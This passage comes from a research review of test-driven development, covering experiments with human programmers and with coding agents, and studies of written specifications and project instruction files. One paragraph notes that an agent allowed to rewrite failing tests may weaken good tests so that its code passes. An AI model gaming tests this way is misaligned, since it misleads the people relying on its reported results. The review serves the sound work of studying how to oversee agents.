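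Each participant worked alone and had two and a half hours per task. The researchers measured quality as the percentage of their own hidden tests that the finished program passed. In the companies, the experiments were part of a training course. Participants learned test-last development on the first day and TDD on the last, and did a task after each. None had prior experience with either method.

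On average, programs written with TDD scored 7.1 percentage points lower than those written with test-last development. The 95% confidence interval runs from 14.5 points lower to 0.3 points higher, so the experiments do not establish that TDD is worse, but they make a substantial benefit for beginners unlikely. Scores within a group typically had a standard deviation of about 28 points, so the difference is about 0.25 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered a small effect.

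Results varied widely around the average. Programmers scored 29 points lower with TDD at one university and 17 points higher at one company, where only eight people took part. Professionals scored about 10 points lower with TDD and students about 6 points lower, but there were only 59 professionals, from four companies, so chance could explain the difference. Santos and colleagues suggest that the professionals' scores fell further because they did better with test-last development, or because they were slower to take up a new method.

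The task mattered far more than the order of steps. Most participants wrote either a program that scores a game of bowling or one that steers an imaginary vehicle around a grid. The estimated scores were:

| Task | Iterative test-last | TDD |
|---|---|---|
| Mars Rover (vehicle on a grid) | 29% | 25% |
| Bowling Scorekeeper | 49% | 46% |

Switching from Mars Rover to bowling raised scores by about 20 points under either method, while switching methods changed them by 3 or 4 points. The bowling specification divides the work into small pieces that a programmer can implement one after another, while the Mars Rover specification describes larger functions and leaves the programmer to divide them. Santos and colleagues think this difference in detail may explain the scores, though the tasks may also differ in difficulty. Karac and Turhan report other experiments that gave some programmers fine-grained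 user stories and others a coarser description. Both the type of description and the task had a significant effect on quality.

An experiment that gives each method a different task can mistake the effect of the task for the effect of the method. In *An Industry Experiment on the Effects of Test-Driven Development*, Tosun, Dieste and colleagues had professionals use test-last development on Mars Rover and TDD on bowling. They found no significant difference in quality. The programmers were more productive with TDD on the simple task, but their productivity dropped sharply when they used it on a complex task in existing code. Part of TDD's apparent advantage on the simple task could be due to bowling being easier than Mars Rover.

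### Test order or short cycles

Programmers told to use TDD may not follow it closely, so a poor result may reflect poor execution. Fucci, Turhan and Oivo (2014), in *Impact of process conformance on the effects of test-driven development*, asked whether programmers who kept closer to the prescribed cycle did better. In data from 22 people, conformance did not predict quality, productivity, the number of tests or how much of the code the tests covered. But a sample this small can easily miss a moderate relationship.

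*Conformance Factor in Test-driven Development* found a weak relationship between how closely programmers followed test-driven development (TDD) and the quality of their code. A tool in the programming editor recorded each edit and test run and classified the sequences as TDD or not. Among the 18 participants using TDD, a rise in conformance from 0% to 100% was associated with a gain of about 9 points in quality, but conformance explained only 13% of the variation and the result met only a lenient standard of statistical significance. Productivity showed no clear relationship with conformance. The TDD group averaged 87.4% on quality and the 16 participants in the test-last group averaged 89.9%, not a significant difference.

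Conformance combines several habits, so a later study took them apart. Fucci, Erdogmus and colleagues (2016), in *A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process*, analysed 82 programming sessions by 39 professionals at two companies, some using TDD and others iterative test-last development. They measured:

- the typical length of a cycle, in minutes
- how much the length varied from cycle to cycle
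- the share of cycles that began with a test
- the share of cycles spent on refactoring

They then looked for the combination of factors that best predicted each of quality and productivity. Neither combination included test order. Quality was about a third of a point lower for each extra minute of cycle length, so moving from the longest cycles, about 50 minutes, to the average of eight corresponds to a gain of about 14 points. Shortening cycles below the usual recommendation of five to ten minutes made little further difference. Steadier cycles also seemed to help, though the evidence for this was weaker. More refactoring was associated with lower quality and productivity, perhaps because the tool also counted edits that added new, untested functions as refactoring.

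The researchers conclude that the claimed benefits of TDD may come from small, steady steps that improve focus. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. The model explained only 12% of the variation in quality. The study did not assign cycle lengths at random, and a programmer who understands a problem will often finish each step quickly, while one who is stuck will have a long cycle and probably write a worse program. The model also had no term for the task, although the three tasks differed in difficulty, so a hard task could have produced both the long cycles and the low scores.

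The finding on test order comes from data with almost no examples of programmers who wrote tests first throughout. On average, only a third of cycles began with a test, and even in the most test-first quarter of sessions, the share was as low as about half. The data can therefore cast doubt only on whether small differences in the amount of test-first work matter.

### Why the findings remain mixed

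Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers compare TDD with. Santos and colleagues list 36 earlier studies, of which 27 were case studies and only eight were experiments. Most compared TDD with the waterfall model, in which programmers write the whole system before testing it. A team that moves from waterfall to TDD changes the order of its steps, shortens its cycles and often does more testing. Comparing TDD with iterative test-last development isolates the effect of the order, and TDD's apparent advantage then tends to shrink or disappear. This fits the idea that most of the benefit comes from short cycles.

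The size of that advantage is also hard to judge from summary tables. Santos and colleagues give a range from −39% to +267%, but it mixes two scales. They explain that 10 bugs with TDD against 30 without would count as 300%. By that rule, the Visual Studio result would count as about 1,100%, but they list the Microsoft and IBM study as 90%, which is a percentage reduction.

Inexperience may account for some of the poor results in experiments. Karac and Turhan cite research showing that TDD experts work in shorter and steadier cycles than novices, and a few days of training cannot produce an expert. However, time alone may not be enough to improve results. Novices who learned TDD still practised it about six months later, and they wrote larger test suites that caught more faults, but their programs were no better and they worked no faster. Santos and colleagues still call for a comparison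 between experts in TDD and experts in test-last development, which would settle the question.

Toy tasks also put TDD at a disadvantage. The researchers' own solutions to the two main tasks took 295 and 89 lines. In a program that small, written in one sitting, a new feature can break few existing ones, so earlier tests have little chance to catch regressions. Those tests may become much more valuable when a team maintains a product for years. Rafique and Misic found that larger tasks were associated with larger gains, which is consistent with this explanation.

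Few studies of TDD check whether participants followed it. Developers rarely practise TDD, even on projects where they say they do, so a success reported in industry may be due to some other way of working, and an experiment that finds no benefit may provide little evidence about TDD done properly.

Finally, the choice of quality measure can change the result. Suppose a task has ten features with ten hidden tests each. One programmer completes three features perfectly and does not start the others, while a second writes rough versions of all ten, each passing six tests. Santos and colleagues count all the tests, which would give the first programmer 30% and the second 60%. The *Dissection* study averages only the features for which at least one test passes, which would give the first 100% and the second 60%. If TDD leads people to finish one feature before starting the next, it will look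 better on the measure that ignores unstarted work.

In *Relevant information in TDD experiment reporting* (2023), Uyaguari, Acuña and colleagues used the experiment by Tosun and colleagues to examine how measurement affects results. When a participant's program did not fit the hidden tests, a researcher could leave it alone, correct minor errors, or interpret the participant's intention and make major changes. This choice affected the scores more than the conclusions, while the choice of test suite had a major effect on both. Most published experiments do not report their tests, so readers often cannot tell how much a result depends on them.

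### What carries over to coding agents

In the experiments by Santos and colleagues, both groups worked from the same written requirements, so the experiments compared two ways of carrying out a specification. Specification-first oversight concerns whether there should be an approved specification at all. The most useful finding for that question is that programmers did better when the task description divided the work into small, well-defined pieces, whether they wrote tests before or after the code. A developer who divides an agent's work before it starts relies on the same idea.

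Several explanations for TDD's poor results do not apply to agents. An agent does not tire of a procedure or resent it, and it does not need months to get used to one. The extra 15% to 35% of development time at Microsoft and IBM was time that employees were paid for, while an agent needs only tokens and some minutes of running time to write more tests. People still spend time wherever they have to write or approve the tests. The figures for programmers are therefore a poor guide to the overhead for agents, which could be higher or lower.

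Short cycles may also help agents, but for a different reason. Fucci and colleagues attribute the benefit to focus, which is a matter of human attention. An agent that runs tests after every small step gets an error message before it builds more code on a mistake, which could help it just as much. Establishing this would require experiments in which agents, rather than humans, work from tests.

More seriously, an agent can build the same misreading into both the test and the code, and strictly following the test-first cycle does not expose it. If the agent wrongly counts a password-reset link's 30-minute lifetime from when the email is sent, its test still fails before the code is written and passes afterwards.

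Human programmers can also carry the same misreading into both the test and the code. Karac and Turhan describe an observational study in which developers who wrote the test first had already thought about how the code should look. But programmers on a team bring different knowledge and can ask the product manager what a sentence in the specification means. If many developers have the same model write both the tests and the code, the same misreading may recur in all their projects, and a second copy of the model may miss it.

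The hidden tests in these experiments were an independent check, which TDD itself lacks. Participants wrote their own tests, yet on the two main tasks their programs passed on average fewer than half of the researchers' tests. Many of those failures probably came from unfinished work rather than misunderstandings, but the participants' own tests could not have shown how much was missing. Having someone else read the code can also help. In a student experiment that Mäkinen and Münch review, code inspection caught more defects than TDD did. Both results favour a check by someone other than the author, which is the part of specification-first oversight that ordinary TDD leaves out.

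Researchers can avoid many of these weaknesses when they test agents. If scores varied as much as they did in the twelve experiments, a study would need about 250 programmers in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a seven-point difference. Researchers can run an agent that many times without recruiting anyone, assign the method at random, and check the log to see whether each test was written before the code. They can also start each run with no memory of earlier ones, so that work done with one method cannot affect later results with the other. The choice of tasks remains a problem. For people, the task mattered more than the method, so one run on each of 250 tasks would reveal more about programming in general than 250 runs on a single task.

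## Experiments in which coding agents work from tests

Researchers use "test-driven" for three ways of working with a coding agent: a person supplies tests and the agent writes code until they pass, the agent writes its own tests before the code, or the agent writes the code and then tests it. Only tests that a person wrote or approved can be an external specification. Results for agents that write their own tests therefore provide little direct evidence about specification-first oversight, but they indicate whether a team could get the same reliability without taking up a person's time.

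### Order, origin and the right to edit

*Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) reviews 87 research and supporting records and finds that studies with similar names often test different things. The review records whether the test came before the code and whether anyone saw it fail for the right reason. It also separates choosing a test's input, which a model can often do, from deciding the right answer, which may need a person.

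If an agent may rewrite a failing test, a later pass can mean that it corrected a bad test or weakened a good one. Supplied tests may also contain information missing from the task description, so an agent may score higher because of that information rather than because it worked test-first. Liang and colleagues extracted their data in a single AI-assisted process without a second reviewer, so their distinctions are more reliable than their counts.

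Many of the experiments use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues, mostly bug reports, from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the text of an issue and the project's code from before the fix, and submits a patch, or set of code changes. The benchmark then runs the tests that the fix should make pass and checks that tests that passed before still pass. The agent normally doesn't see the tests for the fix.

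### When people supply the tests

In *TDFlow*, Han, Maddikayala and colleagues (2025) gave agents those hidden tests. In their workflow, one agent reads the failing tests and the project, then proposes a patch. The workflow runs all the tests, and a separate debugging agent investigates each failure and writes a report. The first agent then uses the reports to propose another patch, for up to ten rounds. No agent may change the tests.

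OpenAI's GPT-5 did the coding and debugging. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet wrote tests from the issue text, and GPT-5 then worked from those tests.

| Tests | Issues resolved | Computing cost per issue |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 94.3% | $1.01 |
| Written by people, no debugging agents | 87.2% | $0.73 |
| Written by a model | 68.0% | $4.12 |

In every row, the tests came before the code and the agent could not edit them, so the 26-point gap between people's tests and the model's reflects who wrote them. Much of the gap is due to bad tests from the model. The workflow resolved 93.3% of the issues for which all of the model's tests were valid, meaning that they failed before the real fix and passed after it. This suggests that a good test is about equally useful whoever writes it, although issues that are easy to test may also be easier to fix.

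A team can expect less than 94.3%, because the tests that guided the agent were also used to score it. The people who wrote those tests generally knew the fix, while a developer who specifies first has to write tests without knowing it. The percentage also excludes 45 of the 500 issues, which the workflow could not run.

The $1.01 does not include the time spent writing tests. If writing them takes half an hour per issue and leads to 26 more resolved issues per hundred, the time is well spent when an unresolved issue would take a developer at least about two hours. The $3.11 saved on computing pays for only a few minutes of that half hour.

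Agents that have the tests do not always use them well. On a smaller set of issues, Han and colleagues gave the human-written tests to five systems, all running GPT-4.1. The systems resolved between 48% and 89%, although some could not run every issue. A sentence can also convey a general rule to a small model more reliably than a few examples can. In an experiment that Liang and colleagues describe, Qwen3.6-27B, a small open model, always implemented a rule correctly when it received the rule in words. When the researchers conveyed the rule only through tests and then changed the expected answers, the model followed the change about 61% of the time (interval 43% to 77%).

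Supplied tests also let an agent work in small steps. In *Scaling Test-Driven Code Generation from Functions to Classes* (2026), models wrote a class (a group of related functions and data) one method at a time, with tests for each method. They produced substantially more correct code than models that wrote the whole class at once, and most methods needed no repair. This fits the idea that short cycles help agents, but the tests also gave the models extra information, which could account for part of the gain.

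GPT-5 was among the strongest models when Han and colleagues ran their experiment, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with a frontier model of 2026. A model that resolved 90% of issues without supplied tests could gain at most ten percentage points from them.

### Telling a small model to follow TDD

A developer can also tell an agent to write tests first. Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) tried this in *TDAD* on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks with Qwen3-Coder 30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters. They compared a default prompt with one that added instructions for test-driven development, and with a third that also included a map of the existing tests a change might break.

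| | Default prompt | TDD instructions | TDD instructions and test map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues resolved | 31% | 31% | 29% |
| Tasks with a patch | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Working tests broken | 562 of 9,245 (6.08%) | 799 of 8,040 (9.94%) | 155 of 8,536 (1.82%) |
| Patches that broke any test | 30.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Patches that broke every test | 3 | 5 | 1 |

TDD instructions alone increased the share of broken tests by more than half, and the map reduced it to less than a third of the original figure. Neither made the agent much better or worse at resolving issues. The agent ran on consumer hardware with up to 15 minutes per task. Alonso and colleagues did not report how the running costs of the three versions compared.

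To build the map, their tool reads the project's code and records which functions call each other, which files import each other, and which tests exercise which code. It then scores each test for its connection to the changed files:

> score = 0.7 × strength of the relationship + 0.3 × confidence in the link

A test that directly exercises changed code has a strength of 0.95 and a confidence of 1, and scores 0.965. A test that only imports a changed file has a strength of 0.50 and a confidence of 0.45, and scores 0.485. The tool keeps up to 50 of the highest-scoring tests and writes the connections to a text file. After changing the code, the agent searches this file, runs the tests it finds, and fixes what it broke.

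Alonso and colleagues offer two explanations for the harm from TDD instructions alone. The first is that the instructions took up space the model needed for the project's code, since it could hold only about 32,000 tokens at a time. The second is that the agent attempted more ambitious fixes across more files without knowing which tests to check. The evidence for the first explanation is mixed, because lengthening the prompt from 49 lines to 119 left the share of resolved issues at 31%.

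A few patches also account for most of the increase in broken tests. With TDD instructions, four patches that broke every test caused 683 of the 799 failures. With the default prompt, two such patches caused 402 of the 562. On two of those four tasks, the default agent submitted no patch, so it could not break any tests. Without these six patches, the shares of broken tests would be about 1.6% with TDD instructions and 1.8% with the default prompt. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that TDD instructions generally make an agent break more tests.

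The benefit of the map is more plausible, because a patch that breaks every test probably stops the program from loading, and running almost any relevant test would reveal that. But the map did not reduce the share of patches that broke something. It mostly prevented large failures, partly because the agent submitted no patch on 26 tasks with the map, compared with 14 under the default prompt. An empty patch is usually much easier for a team to deal with than one that breaks 300 tests.

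The model was also much less capable than frontier models. Alonso and colleagues stored its parameters as 4-bit numbers, which makes a model small enough to run on a home computer but loses some precision. They note that the same model resolves about 52% of SWE-bench Verified issues in a fuller set-up, compared with 31% in theirs. A frontier model with more room for context may follow TDD instructions without losing track of the code. The researchers ran no significance tests, and their follow-up with another small model covered only 25 tasks. In that follow-up, the agent resolved eight tasks with the map and six without it, and neither version broke any tests.

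Results for other models are similarly inconclusive. Liang and colleagues report a benchmark in which Claude Haiku 4.5 received written TDD instructions. With general instructions, it passed four of 14 tasks instead of three, and average token use rose from 83,000 to 148,000. With instructions for one web framework, it passed seven of ten instead of eight, and average token use fell from 374,000 to 236,000. A difference of one task could easily be chance.

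*From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) reports clearer gains for web applications. Every TDD strategy improved MiniMax M3's average accuracy on 20 cases, with both a minimal coding agent and a full-featured one. TDD did not consistently help Qwen3.5 when the model had to interpret the test failures as well as write the application, which suggests that an agent needs some skill to benefit from failing tests.

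### When the agent may revise its own tests

*TDD-Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the best results for agents that write tests first. The experiment used RepoEval, a set of 455 functions removed from eight Python projects. The agent writes tests for a missing function, then writes the function and runs the tests. It may then revise the function, the tests or both, for up to ten rounds. The function counts as correct if it passes the project's own tests, which the agent never sees.

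The researchers compared this method with mini-SWE-agent, a simple open-source coding agent, and with reduced versions of their own system. The table gives the share of correct functions.

| Method | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 61.3% | 84.2% | 53.0% |
| Code only | 68.4% | 73.6% | 53.0% |
| Code only, with repeated self-review | 72.1% | 81.5% | 54.1% |
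| Tests first, no revision | 69.9% | 76.5% | 54.5% |
| Tests first, only code revised | 70.1% | 79.6% | 57.4% |
| Tests first, both revised | 78.2% | 90.8% | 59.3% |

The full method beat mini-SWE-agent by 6 to 17 points, but only part of that gain came from the tests. With GPT-5-mini, the code-only version beat mini-SWE-agent by seven points, which came from differences in the tools and prompts. Writing tests first without later revision added only 1.5 to 3 points to the code-only result.

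Letting the agent edit its tests made more difference, adding between 2 and 11 points. When the agent could not correct its tests, two of the three models did worse than when they reviewed their code without any tests. Yet the agents in Han and colleagues' workflow resolved 94.3% of issues with human-written tests that they could not edit. Locking a test preserves any mistakes in it as well as the protection it gives, so locking is valuable when a person has checked the tests, but an agent that has to rely on its own guesses should be able to correct its tests.

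Yu and colleagues' experiment can't separate the effect of writing tests first from the effect of repeated feedback, because it didn't include an agent that writes code first and then revises both code and tests. They came closer to separating the two when they removed the instruction to design tests from an otherwise similar prompt for 224 short programming problems. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 1.7 points.

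The full method used 3% to 34% more input tokens and 30% to 67% more output tokens than mini-SWE-agent, depending on the model. On a local machine, the average time per task with Qwen rose from 27 to 48 seconds. The method did not require a person to write or approve anything.

However, most of the functions that failed the project's tests had passed the agent's own tests. Some of the agent's tests were valid but too weak to expose the fault, and others expected the wrong answer.

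Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, found the same weakness on SWE-bench Verified. Before any additional training, the median test that Qwen3-Coder-30B wrote for its patches had no assertions, which are the statements that compare a result with what the program should do. Such a test can hardly reject a wrong patch. This may also help explain why TDD instructions did so little for the compressed version of the model in TDAD.

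The researchers first trained the model on examples of earlier repairs. Afterwards, only 26.8% of the patches that passed the model's own tests were correct. They then rewarded the model for correct patches and for tests that rejected deliberately broken ones. The share of passing patches that were correct rose to 41.7%, and the share of issues resolved on the first attempt rose from 35.2% to 43.0%. Better training can thus make an agent's own tests more useful, but most of the patches that passed these tests were still wrong.

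### When tests come after the code

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, examined whether models write worse tests after writing faulty code. The study used five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and three sets of short Python tasks. The researchers collected faulty programs the models had written and asked the models to test them. In one condition, the model wrote the tests in the same conversation as the faulty code. In the other, it started a new conversation and saw only the task description.

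A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. Tests written after the code detected about 14% of faults, and tests written from the description alone detected 25%. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for Llama 3.3 to 18 for GPT-4.1-mini and was statistically significant for all five models.

Asking the model to reason step by step or to check its own tests did not remove the disadvantage of seeing the code. Konstantinou and colleagues suspect that tests written from the description alone had better expected answers, since these tests were not more numerous and did not consistently run more of the code.

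Although the experiment is often relevant to the order of work, it varied only whether the model could see the code. A tester who starts a new conversation after the code is finished and reads only the task description should do as well as one who writes the tests beforehand. A team can therefore get this benefit without a gate by hiding the code from the agent that writes the tests.

The benefit is also limited. Suppose 20% of tasks contain a fault and the agent repairs every fault that its tests detect. Faults would remain in 17.2% of tasks if the tests were written after the code, and in 15% if they were written from the description. The researchers deliberately chose hard-to-detect faults, so detection could be better in ordinary work, where some faults are obvious. They studied only faulty programs and did not measure how often the tests would have rejected correct code, or what the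 tests cost to run.

### Whether new tests improve the result

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines whether agents that write tests resolve more issues. Models running in mini-SWE-agent on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks differed widely in how often they wrote tests. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote new test files in 83.6% of tasks and resolved 74.4%, while GPT-5.2 wrote them in only 2.4% of tasks and resolved 71.8%.

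These models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also changed the instructions. They asked two models that wrote fewer tests to write new test files, and asked two that wrote many not to write any. They compared each run with the same model's run under the original prompt, for a total of 2,000 pairs.

| Model and new instruction | Issues resolved | Change, with 95% interval | Input tokens |
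|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, write tests | 359 → 359 | 0 points (−2.8 to 2.8) | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, write tests | 371 → 366 | −1.0 (−3.4 to 1.4) | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, write no tests | 317 → 304 | −2.6 (−6.4 to 1.2) | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner, write no tests | 300 → 291 | −1.8 (−5.8 to 2.2) | −32.9% |

None of the differences in resolved issues was statistically significant. Token use changed significantly for every model except Gemini. Gemini's instruction changed whether it wrote a test file on only 37% of tasks.

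The agents could still run each project's existing tests under either prompt, so the experiment measured the value of new test files, not testing in general. The agents often used those files to inspect the program. For the issues it resolved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 20 statements that printed a value and only five assertions. Printing values can help an agent understand a program, but the agent can often print them without creating a test file.

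This may also explain why Yu and colleagues found a larger benefit. Their agent could not run the project's existing tests, so its own tests were its only source of feedback from running the code. An agent working on a project with a good test suite has less to gain from writing more tests.

The results do not rule out a benefit from new tests. Each model ran only once under each prompt, and some of the paired runs used different software versions or access routes. The intervals also include losses large enough to matter to a team, such as six points for Kimi. Kimi and DeepSeek together resolved 22 fewer issues out of 1,000 when told not to write tests, which could be a real effect or chance.

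Even a small benefit from agent-written tests could justify the tokens they use. If Kimi's loss of 13 issues was real, its test files used about 12.6 million extra input tokens for each additional issue resolved. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, that is about $13, far less than the cost of an hour of a developer's time. A team that pays only for tokens can reasonably let an agent write tests whose benefit is too small for a 500-task experiment to detect. Tests that a person must write or approve need a much larger benefit to justify them.

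## Experiments that add a written specification

Researchers have also given coding agents prose specifications and measured the effect on correctness and cost. In most of these experiments, an agent wrote the specification and nobody approved it, so they measure what a written specification adds to an agent's work without the human part of specification-first oversight. A few used text written by people, and one examined how an approved specification affects the people who review the code.

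### Specifications that agents write for other agents

*SpecFirst* uses ProgramBench, a set of 200 command-line programs that agents have to rebuild from scratch. The agent receives a program's documentation and a copy of the program that it can run but not read. In the direct version, one agent tries out the program and writes code in any order. In the other version, a specification agent first runs the program with empty inputs, malformed files and unusual combinations of options, and observes the output, error messages and exit codes. It then writes a specification under six headings: overview, flags, input, output format, error patterns and edge cases. A second agent, running the same model, receives this specification along with the original documentation and the program, and writes the code.

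Hidden tests check whether the new program behaves like the original. The table gives the average share of tests passed and the computing cost per program.

| Model | Tests passed, direct | Tests passed, spec first | Cost, direct | Cost, spec first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.7% | 40.8% | $2.56 | $3.79 (+48%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 27.5% | 31.4% | $2.03 | $3.17 (+56%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 39.1% | 41.8% | $0.35 | $0.53 (+51%) |
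| GPT-5.5, high effort | 59.0% | 65.1% | $2.54 | $5.85 (+130%) |

All four gains are statistically significant. The paper reports relative gains of 6.9% to 21.3%, which correspond to absolute gains of 2.7 to 7.2 percentage points.

With GPT-5.5, the specification added $3.31 to the cost of each program, or $662 for all 200. The number of programs that passed at least 90% of their tests rose from 11 to 33, so each additional near-complete program cost about $30. The number that passed at least 95% rose from 3 to 13, at $66 for each additional program. These costs are small compared with a developer's wages, but a program that fails one test in twenty still needs work.

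Upgrading the model cost less per point gained than adding a specification. Moving from GPT-5.4-mini to GPT-5.5 without a spec added 20 points for $2.19 per program, or 11 cents a point. Adding the spec to GPT-5.5 cost 54 cents a point. A team already using the best model it can get can't upgrade.

The spec seems to help partly because it preserves what an agent has learned. When GPT-5.5 rebuilt a template tool called gomplate without a spec, it read a list of the tool's function groups on its fourth turn, but never referred to six of those groups again and left all six out of its program, which made 126 tests fail. With a spec, agents started writing code earlier, and their finished programs were 7% to 29% longer.

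The researchers also examined 50 failed tests from the spec-first runs. In 40% of them, the spec had omitted the behaviour or described it wrongly or too vaguely. In 52%, the spec was right but the code didn't follow it. A person who corrected the spec before coding began could have prevented at most 40% of these failures.

The main limit on this result is that the specification agent had a finished program to consult. A team moving an old system to a new language also has one, but a team adding a new feature usually has no existing version of it to consult and has to get the missing details from a person.

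The system in *WiseSpec* (Tian, 2026) starts from an issue in an existing project. It collects relevant code, writes structured requirements, generates code and tests from them, and runs the tests. If a test fails, it looks for a conflict, omission or ambiguity in the requirements, rewrites them and tries again. Tian compared the system with Claude Code on 100 randomly chosen tasks from each of three benchmarks. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the share of issues resolved rose from 36% to 39% on SWE-bench Lite, from 46% to 51% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 24% to 35% on the harder SWE-bench Pro. With Claude Opus 4.8, it rose from 53% to 56% on SWE-bench Pro, a difference that could easily be chance in a sample of 100.

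Some of the gain may have little to do with requirements. On SWE-bench Lite with DeepSeek, only 72% of Claude Code's patches could be applied to the project, while all of WiseSpec's could. Among the patches that could be applied, 50% of Claude Code's were correct, compared with 39% of WiseSpec's. Claude Code also did better on this measure in three of the other five comparisons with DeepSeek and Qwen. This measure may be unfair to WiseSpec, since the tasks on which Claude Code produced no usable patch were perhaps harder. Tian's three-page paper gives no costs, though a system that repeatedly generates and tests code presumably costs more than one that does so once.

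In *Spec Kit Agents*, Taghavi and Bhavani (2026) tested the core workflow of GitHub's Spec Kit. Agents running MiniMax-M2.5 built 32 features in five open-source projects, building each feature in four ways. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the results from 1 to 5 for completeness, correctness, style and maintainability. "Hooks" here are extra steps that search the project before each phase and check the result afterwards.

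| | Without hooks | With hooks |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to code | 3.46 | 3.50 |
| Spec, plan and tasks first | 3.51 | 3.66 |

The three planning documents alone raised the average score by 0.05 overall but lowered it in two of the five projects. Completed runs took about 24 minutes with the documents and 14 without, although the two averages cover somewhat different tasks. Adding hooks to the full workflow raised the model-assigned score by 0.15, a statistically significant gain, but human evaluators did not favor the version with hooks. In 60 blind votes on six features, they preferred the version without hooks 19 times and the version with hooks 8 times, and called the other 33 a tie.

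Every plan in the experiment was approved automatically, as if by a developer who starts each step without reading the documents. The results suggest that such a developer gains very little from waiting ten minutes.

### Instructions written once for every task

Many projects contain a file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that coding agents read at the start of every task. It typically describes the project's structure, tools and conventions. A team writes the file once, so writing it adds very little time per task.

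*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) measured whether such files help on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite and 138 new tasks from 12 less popular projects whose developers had written their own files. Four models, including Qwen3-30B-Coder, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, attempted the tasks with no file, with a model-generated file, or, on the new tasks, with the developers' file.

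Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on SWE-bench Lite and 2 points on the new tasks. Developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Generated files raised computing costs by 20% and 23% on the two sets, and developers' files raised them by up to 19%.

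The agents followed the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task, compared with less than 0.01 times otherwise. They also ran more tests, read more files and used more reasoning tokens. This extra work didn't significantly increase the number of tasks they solved, and descriptions of the project's structure didn't help them find the relevant files sooner.

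*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 on up to 17 tasks from three projects, for 288 scored runs. With the full file in the prompt, Claude's success rate went from 53% to 56% and GPT-5.5's from 59% to 57%. With so few tasks, the experiment had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point effect, so the result adds little to the larger study. Khatri's analysis of the near misses is more useful. It attributes most of them to poor design choices or subtle mistakes, which no fact about the project would have prevented. One file did help by warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes, which led Claude to run the whole suite less often and finish about a quarter sooner.

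A project file mostly tells an agent how to work, not what the finished software must do. For their new tasks, Gloaguen and colleagues gave the agent a description of the expected behaviour in every experimental condition, so their experiment shows what general guidance adds to a task specification.

*Specification Before Generation* (Dhuri, 2026) tested a 267-word standing text made up mostly of requirements, such as storing money as exact decimals, including a time zone with every timestamp, and ensuring that a payment request sent twice takes effect only once. Five models each wrote code for 50 finance, healthcare and insurance tasks, with and without this text. Dhuri fixed the hypotheses and analysis in advance and kept the first output for every task.

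Automatic checkers found 148 defects without the text and 23 with it. Every model improved significantly. GPT-5.6, which started with the fewest defects, went from 12 to 4, while Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 44 to 9. An independent security scanner found 53 serious or moderate problems without the text and 11 with it.

GPT-5.6 had the least to gain from the specification, but still avoided eight defects in 50 tasks with it. If the specification took two hours to write (a hypothetical figure), that would be 15 minutes of writing per defect avoided. The time per defect would fall as the team reused the specification.

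However, the checkers looked for violations of the kinds of rule in the text, and Dhuri did not test whether the programs worked. Gloaguen and colleagues also found that agents followed written rules, but scored the agents on whether the software passed its tests. The two results are compatible. Preventing known mistakes with a short list of requirements takes little effort, but neither experiment shows that standing instructions make an agent better at the task itself.

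### Specifications that people write

*How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026) comes closest to studying the human side of specification-first oversight. In the experiment, 72 people with some training in requirements wrote a small Python program with ChatGPT-4o, a much weaker model than those of late 2026. Half wrote a function that suggests meeting times, and half wrote one that checks whether limited resources can meet a list of requests. The task descriptions were deliberately vague. For instance, the meeting function had to respect "typical working hours", but the description didn't define them.

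One group of 24 started prompting immediately. A second group first filled in a template with the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. A third group used a longer template that also included invariants, forbidden behaviour, edge cases and rules for breaking ties.

| Group | Hidden tests failed, out of 33 | Error in own estimate of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| No specification | 21.5 | 23 points too high |
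| Short template | 19.7 | 6 points too high |
| Long template | 11.4 | 22 points too low |

The short template reduced failures by 8.7% and the long one by 47.2%. The differences between the groups were highly significant in the main analysis. In a second analysis that adjusted for the task, the long template's effect was about the same size but was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Only one participant passed every test.

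The hidden tests somewhat favoured the long template. Onagh and Nayebi wrote them to cover constraints, invariants, ties, edge cases and unsupported assumptions, and the template's headings prompted people to consider nearly the same things. A real user's expectations will not match a template so closely. The result still suggests that a spec is worth the time when it settles cases the request left open, and that restating the goal in a tidy format helps little.

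People who used the long template misjudged their code about as much as those with no specification, although Onagh and Nayebi describe the template as improving people's judgement. The template's users trusted their code too little rather than too much. That is the safer mistake, since it leads people to waste time checking correct code instead of releasing faulty code.

### Reviewing code against an approved specification

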